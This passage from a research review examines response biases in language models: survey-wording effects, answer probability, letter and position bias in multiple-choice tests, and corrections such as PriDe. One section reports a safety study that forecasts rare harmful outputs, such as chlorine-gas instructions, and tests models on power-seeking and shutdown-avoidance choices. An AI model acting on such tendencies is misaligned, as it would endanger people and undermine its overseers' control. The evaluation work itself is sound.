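Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models react to survey wording as people do. They made 2,578 pairs of original and modified versions of questions from Pew Research surveys. Some modifications, such as replacing "allow" with "forbid", are known to change people's answers, while others, such as typing errors, are known not to. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered each version 50 times.

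No model matched the human pattern on all five kinds of wording change, and typing errors significantly changed the answers of every model. In people, rewording a choice as "Wouldn't you agree that..." increases agreement. In the models, the average change ranged from −11.9 for the base version of Llama 2 13B to +18.5 for a tuned version of Llama 2 70B, apparently in percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the same questions changed by 5.5 with the rewording and by −28.7 when the researchers scrambled letters within words.

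The largest wording effect may come from a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question. For "allow" and "forbid", Tjuatja and colleagues subtracted the share of "yes" answers to the "forbid" question from the share of "no" answers to the "allow" question. A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time to both questions would score 20 − 80 = −60. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored −60.4. In the sample questions they print, "yes" is always option A, so the tendency could be toward the word "yes" or the letter A. To separate the two, a researcher would have to make "yes" option A in half of the prompts and option B in the rest.

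The chat versions of Llama 2, which had further training on human feedback, reacted less to most of the wording changes but more to the typing errors. A base rate measured on a cleanly written empty prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model answers questions that users type.

### The probability of a whole answer

Open tasks have no list of options, but some correct answers are still much more probable as text than others. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether this difference affects accuracy on tasks where it shouldn't. They gave five models 11 tasks that mostly have a single correct answer, such as reversing a list of words or decoding a message by moving each letter 13 places back in the alphabet.

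GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it reversed lists of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. In one counting example, it answered 30, which is much more common in text than 29, both when there were 30 letters and when there were 29.

Bayes' rule suggests how this can happen:

P(answer | task) ∝ P(answer) × P(task | answer).

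For a coded message, the last factor should be zero for every answer except the right one, so the first factor shouldn't matter. But if the model decodes imperfectly, several sentences remain possible. If the coded text fits the right sentence ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 50 times more common, the model writes the wrong one. As with answer letters, the base rate matters most when the model is unsure of the content.

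This finding is related to the claim about base rates but does not test it directly. McCoy and colleagues used the probability of a complete sentence, which depends on its content, whereas a label's base rate comes from a prompt with no content. They also predicted how often the model would be right, not which wrong answers it would give. A researcher could use the counting task to link the two by measuring the base rate of each number on a counting prompt with no list, then checking whether the model's wrong answers favour the numbers with high base rates.

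Most of the experiments used plain prompts, and McCoy and colleagues note that chain of thought can raise accuracy substantially. They claim that improbable answers are harder for a model than probable ones, but the gap shouldn't be assumed to be the same size in models trained to reason as in GPT-4.

### A forecast that worked within one format

Output probabilities measured in a small test have successfully forecast a model's behaviour across many more requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict whether a model would do something harmful, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. For each request in the test, they measured the probability that the model's output would show the behaviour. This probability can be measured even when the behaviour never appears in the test.

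The risk depends mainly on the few requests with the highest p, so the method extrapolates from the ten highest. It first converts each p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that among the highest scores the share S of requests scoring above ψ follows

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores. They then set S to 1/n to get the highest score expected among n requests, −(ln n + b)/a, and convert that score back to a probability.

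Suppose that in a test with 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, over a tenfold change in rarity. The extrapolation assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold change, which gives a highest probability of about 0.2% among 10,000 requests and 1.7% among 100,000.

In tests on harmful chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The forecast was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. If the 1.7 and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5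 orders of magnitude on average.

Jones and colleagues' success doesn't show that a cloze base rate would forecast choices in another format. They measured the probability of the behaviour itself on real requests and assumed that later requests would come from the same distribution, so only the number of requests changed. A cloze forecast removes the question's content, changes the format and sometimes measures a different token.

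They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 instructions describing the model's role. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They warn that these choices may not reflect what the model does in response to open-ended prompts. The extrapolation also works regardless of why a probability is high. If a role description made the model more likely to choose A, and A was the power-seeking option, the method could accurately forecast a letter preference that looked like a desire for power. Asking each question again with the options swapped would show whether the model was favoring the letter or the power-seeking answer.

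## Changing the base rate to test for cause

Near-perfect correlations can't show that base rates cause a model's choices, though they led Moore and colleagues to suggest "a strong causal link". A model could learn to write A on empty prompts and, separately, to choose the first option on real questions. The two tendencies would correlate even if removing one left the other unchanged.

The most direct test for cause is to rename the labels, which changes their base rates. Moving the contents between labels shows how much of a bias comes from letters and positions. Dividing an estimated bias out of the probabilities shows whether the estimate is the right size.

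### Renaming the labels

1. Shuffle the option texts of some hard questions, run them with the labels A to D, and record the model's wrong choices.
2. Measure base rates on empty prompts for A to D and for several other label sets, such as R, S, N and V, the numbers 1 to 4, and four rare symbols.
3. Calculate the bias that each new set should produce, and write it down.
4. Run the same questions with the new labels and compare the wrong choices with the forecast.

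The forecast should concern the change in the model's guesses, because position bias then cancels. Take the questions where the first two options are both wrong. If labels and positions multiply, the model's guesses there follow

g₁ / g₂ = [B(l₁) / B(l₂)]^β × (w₁ / w₂),

where g₁ and g₂ are the shares of guesses for the first and second options, l₁ and l₂ are their labels, B is the base rate, and w₁ and w₂ are the model's preferences for the two positions. As before, β measures how strongly base rates carry over. Renaming changes B and should leave w₁ / w₂ alone.

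Suppose that A and B have base rates of 0.40 and 0.20, and that their replacements, R and S, have base rates of 0.15 and 0.30. The ratio of base rates falls from 2 to 0.5, a factor of four. Suppose also that the model guessed the first option three times as often as the second under the old labels. If its guesses shift in proportion to the base rates, so that β is 1, this ratio of guesses should fall from 3 to 0.75. If it stays at 3, the base rates have no effect on this choice. If it falls to 1.5, β is 0.5.

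Renaming the labels can change more than their base rates. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes earlier work in which some attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens, promoted the correct letter according to its place in the label order. This pattern held only partly for labels other than A to D. A model may therefore identify fewer correct answers when the labels are rare symbols, and its bias would grow because it guesses more. Looking only at wrong choices reduces this problem. Shuffling the four familiar letters also helps because the tokens stay the same.

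Varying the worked examples in a prompt is one way to change base rates without changing the labels. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answers of MMLU from A to B, C and D in turn. For Qwen3 1.7B, the gap between the best and worst letter was 15.3 percentage points without examples and 56.9 with five. They did not measure base rates. A researcher could vary how many of the examples have B as their answer, measure B's base rate after each set, and check whether the model chooses B more often as that base rate rises. The examples might still influence the choices in some other way, so this test works best alongside renaming.

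### Moving the contents

Permuting the option texts while keeping the labels in place doesn't change the label base rates, but it shows whether the model chooses an option for its content or its position. If the model picks hydrogen wherever it appears, there is no bias to explain on that question.

Recent models still have some bias when they answer directly. Among the eight models that Li and colleagues tested, the gap without examples ranged from 1.6 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 15.3 for Qwen3 1.7B. They conclude that larger models are less biased, but the gap was larger for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 (12.1 points) than for the 8B version (6.6). When the prompt added "Let's think step by step", no gap exceeded 5.1 points.

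A always came first in that experiment, so it can't separate letters from positions. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated them by asking each question twice and counting how often the model changed its answer. They changed the second prompt in one of three ways:

- In the label swap, the contents stay where they are and the labels run from D to A. A model that always picks the same letter changes its answer, and a model that always picks the same position does not.
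- In the order swap, each content keeps its label but the whole list runs backwards. Now only the model that always picks the same position changes its answer.
- In the content swap, the labels stay in alphabetical order and the contents run backwards. Both models change their answers.

The table gives the percentage of changed answers. Winogrande is a fill-in-the-blank test with two options.

| Model and benchmark | Label swap | Order swap | Content swap |
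|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Winogrande | 4.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, Winogrande | 88.7 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, Winogrande | 96.3 | 20.1 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 24.2 | 31.0 | 28.8 |
| Gemini Pro, MMLU | 19.0 | 32.1 | 36.3 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 15.9 | 25.6 | 32.1 |

On Winogrande, the 7B model nearly always chose the same position and the 13B model nearly always chose the same letter. Swapping only the content would not have revealed this difference. A label base rate averaged over all orderings might predict the 13B model's choices, but it would not help predict the 7B model's.

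Zheng and colleagues separated labels from positions in a different way. They first shuffled the labels, so that B could appear beside the option in any position. If GPT-3.5's bias came only from position, this should have made its accuracy the same for every letter, but the spread of its four accuracies on MMLU fell only from 5.5 points to 5.1. When they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option, the spread fell to 1.0. Across 20 models, removing the labels reduced the spread on MMLU by an average of 6.4 points. They conclude that most of the bias comes from the label tokens and that position bias exists but is irregular.

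Shuffling the labels gives cleaner evidence than removing them, because for the open-weight models, removal also meant comparing the probabilities of whole answer texts instead of letters, which could account for part of the drop. In Llama 2 13B, the spread rose from 7.5 to 9.6 points instead of falling. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and found that removing the labels made them put the correct answer first more often.

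Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 were more sensitive to order than to labels in 17 of 18 comparisons. This need not contradict the conclusion that labels matter most, because the two measures differ. The percentage of changed answers includes changes in every direction, while the spread rises only if the changes favour particular letters. Reordering could change a third of a model's answers even if the model preferred no letter or position. The three commercial models and Llama 2 70B also changed their answers more often on harder MMLU subjects, as one would expect if content usually determines the answers to easy questions.

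### Dividing the bias out

Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe (short for debiasing with prior estimation), starts from the assumption that letter preferences and content multiply:

P(a | q, π) = p(a) × c(o) / Z.

P(a | q, π) is the probability of label a on question q when the option contents are in order π, p(a) is the model's prior preference for the label, o is the option text at a, and c(o) is the model's belief in that text. Z makes the four probabilities sum to one.

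The researcher rotates the contents so that every text stands at every label once. When she averages the logarithms of a label's four probabilities, the same four beliefs enter the average for A as for B, C and D. They therefore drop out of the comparison, and so does Z. What remains is

p(a) ∝ exp[(1/4) Σ_π ln P(a | q, π)],

which is the geometric mean of the label's four probabilities, rescaled so that the labels sum to one. She needs no answer key.

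Take the question about the Jovian planets with invented numbers. The model's preferences for A to D are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 : 1, and its beliefs in hydrogen, helium, carbon and oxygen have the same ratio. It then produces these probabilities:

| Contents at A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen, helium, carbon, oxygen | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Helium, carbon, oxygen, hydrogen | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.267 |
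| Carbon, oxygen, hydrogen, helium | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Oxygen, hydrogen, helium, carbon | 0.267 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Geometric mean | 0.431 | 0.215 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Estimated prior | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The estimate recovers the 4 : 2 : 1 : 1 preference exactly. In the second row, the model would answer A (helium), but dividing that row by the prior gives 1.07, 0.53, 0.53 and 2.13, so the corrected answer is D (hydrogen).

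PriDe saves compute by rotating only a small sample of questions, such as 5%, and averaging their priors. It then divides the probabilities on the remaining questions by that average. On the ARC science questions, this reduced the spread by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average over the 20 models, with 15% more compute. Rotating every question and averaging the probabilities reduced the spread by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but took four times the compute.

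The correction mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was typically one of the model's original top two. This fits the idea that a prior determines the answer when the content doesn't. The correction helped on average, but not in every case. On MMLU, the spread fell from 5.5 to 2.8 points for GPT-3.5 but rose from 4.1 to 5.7 for Llama 2 70B, which had little bias to begin with.

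A change in the model's choices after dividing the bias out doesn't show what caused the bias, because dividing a letter's score by any above-average number lowers it regardless of the cause. The amount of bias left is more informative. If the spread falls close to zero, the estimated prior has the right shape and size, and if the bias reverses, the prior was too strong. Zheng and colleagues found that their priors usually correlated strongly with each model's accuracy by letter, though only moderately in three models. Even where the ranking matched, as in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models, the size could differ.

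For GPT-3.5, Wei and colleagues used a simpler divisor, the share of choices that each letter received on about 200 validation questions. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points on MMLU and by 8.4 to 9.7 on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Choice shares only roughly approximate a prior, because a model that knows some of the answers spreads its choices more evenly, which makes the correction too small. A share can also be zero, which makes it impossible to divide by. Llama 2 7B, for example, never chose D on ARC.

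### From one subject to another

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a prior from one domain works in another. They treated ARC and the four subject groups of MMLU as five domains, estimated each prior from 5% of the questions in one, and applied it to the others. The priors transferred reasonably well and still reduced the bias. Accuracy could fall slightly when the domains were far apart, such as when a prior from MMLU's science or humanities questions was applied to ARC. Transfer was also slightly worse when the prompt included five examples.

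These priors transferred between subjects much better than Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections did between prompt formats, where only about one transfer in ten succeeded. The two studies used different models and criteria, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But the contrast suggests that a label preference depends more on how the researcher asks a question than on its subject.

### Does the meaning of the options leak into the prior?

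Moore and colleagues object that Zheng and colleagues' measurement "does not control for potential semantic confounds", meaning that the content of real options affects the estimate. Moore and colleagues therefore use empty prompts.

In the worked example, the model gives hydrogen four times the weight of carbon, and the estimated prior is still exact. The effect of a text's meaning cancels out as long as it doesn't depend on the text's label. But an option such as "both A and B" changes its meaning when the texts switch labels, and the first option's text might affect the model more than the others do. Suppose that hydrogen's weight doubles, but only when it is at A. The geometric mean for A then rises by 19% relative to those of the other labels (a factor of the fourth root of 2), and the estimated prior for A goes from 0.50 to 0.54. The objection is valid in such cases, but an interaction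 of this size changes the estimate only slightly.

The data also count against a large effect of meaning on the estimated priors. Zheng and colleagues got stable priors from samples of 2% to 20% of the questions. If meaning had strongly affected the estimates, priors from one subject should have failed in another. Empty prompts aren't free of meaning either, since four identical options make an odd question. A direct test would estimate the prior twice for the same questions, once with their own options and once with options from unrelated questions, none of which is correct. If the two priors match, meaning has little influence on them.

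Position is the more serious confound when measuring a label base rate. PriDe leaves the labels in alphabetical order, so its prior combines a preference for the letter A with a preference for the first option. Zheng and colleagues accept this because they want to remove both preferences. Moore and colleagues' averaged base rates exclude the effect of position, so a fair comparison with PriDe's prior needs base rates from the alphabetical ordering alone.

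### Finding and editing the bias inside a model

Researchers can try to change the component of an open-weight model that produces the bias. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) looked for this component in four sizes of GPT-2. Each layer adds many stored vectors, called value vectors, to the model's running state, and each vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Li and Gao found a few vectors, mostly in later layers, that strongly favoured "A" over the correct letter.

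One such vector in GPT-2 Medium also promotes "a", "an", "another" and "the". This is good evidence that the base rate and the choices share a source, because a component that favours English articles could make A more likely both on an empty prompt and on a real question. The base rate would then be an effect of that component rather than the cause of the choices.

Li and Gao then edited these vectors and reported an average accuracy above 70% across datasets and model sizes. However, their test sets exclude every question whose correct answer is A, so an edit that stopped the model from ever answering A would raise accuracy without making the model any fairer. One dataset had only two options and the correct one was always B, so never choosing A would score 100%. Swapping the model's attention between A and the correct option gave GPT-2 Medium an accuracy above 90% on that dataset, but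 this result has the same problem. A rerun should include questions whose answer is A and measure the base rates before and after the edit.

In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked with newer models. They shuffled the options of 32 questions and subtracted a model's average internal state when it was right from its average state when it was wrong. The difference was largest in the final layers. They then zeroed the 32 rows of the output matrix that interacted most with this difference (128 rows for one model), about 0.002% of the weights.

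On ARC, the edit raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 52.3% to 56.7%. It also reduced the divergence between the model's answer shares and the answer key's, which is zero for a perfect match, from 0.494 to 0.302. Mistral 7B hardly changed. The edit may not target label preferences alone, because a difference between right and wrong answers may also reflect the model's uncertainty. But the estimate carried over between datasets. The difference computed on ARC reduced the divergence on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by 36%, while the difference computed on CommonsenseQA itself reduced it by 22%.

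### Trying a correction in another format

Choi and colleagues' results also show that a correction for label probabilities may have little to do with written answers. For Llama 3 8B on ARC, the divergence was 0.494 in the label probabilities but 0.007 in the generated text. Dividing out the bias found in the probabilities would have damaged written answers that were almost unbiased. For Bloomz, the divergence was 0.283 in the probabilities and 0.208 in the text, so a correction might have helped.

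Part of Llama 3's gap may come from the scoring. Choi and colleagues add the logits of "A" with and without a leading space, which amounts to multiplying the two probabilities instead of adding them. A version of the letter that the model would never write can then affect the choice.

Counterfactual prompts raise a different problem, because preferring to write C is different from preferring to write "Yes" after C. In Llama 3.1, dividing by the cloze base rates would have increased the bias. Even translating the questions can change a bias. Using step-by-step prompts with GPT-5.2, Li and colleagues measured a gap between letters of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese.

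We can only find out by trying the correction in each format. PriDe's formula needs one score per label, so it can be adapted.

1. Choose models that show a clear label bias, shuffle the option texts of a set of hard questions, and set half of the questions aside for testing.
2. On the other half, rotate the contents and estimate a separate prior for cloze prompts, counterfactual prompts and written answers. For counterfactual prompts, use the probability of "Yes" after each letter. For written answers, sample perhaps 20 replies per rotation, record refusals separately, and add half a reply to each letter's count so that no logarithm is infinite.
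3. Measure the cloze base rates on empty prompts as a fourth estimate.
4. Apply all four estimates to all three formats on the test questions. For written answers, divide each letter's count by the prior and take the highest result.
5. Repeat the corrections with each prior's values reassigned to the wrong letters, as a control.
6. Compare the spread that remains in each case.

If the cloze base rates reduce the spread on counterfactual prompts nearly as much as the counterfactual prior does, the two formats share a bias that empty prompts can measure. If only the counterfactual prior reduces the spread, the formats don't share such a bias. If the cloze base rates increase the spread, the relationship is reversed, as it seems to be in Llama 3.1.

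Even if cloze base rates predict choices in the other formats, the formats may not share a cause. To test whether they do, the researcher can gradually weaken a component that promotes A, measuring the cloze base rate and the choices in all three formats at each step. If the base rate and the frequency of choosing A in the cloze format fall together while the counterfactual choices stay the same, something elsewhere in the model drives the counterfactual choices.
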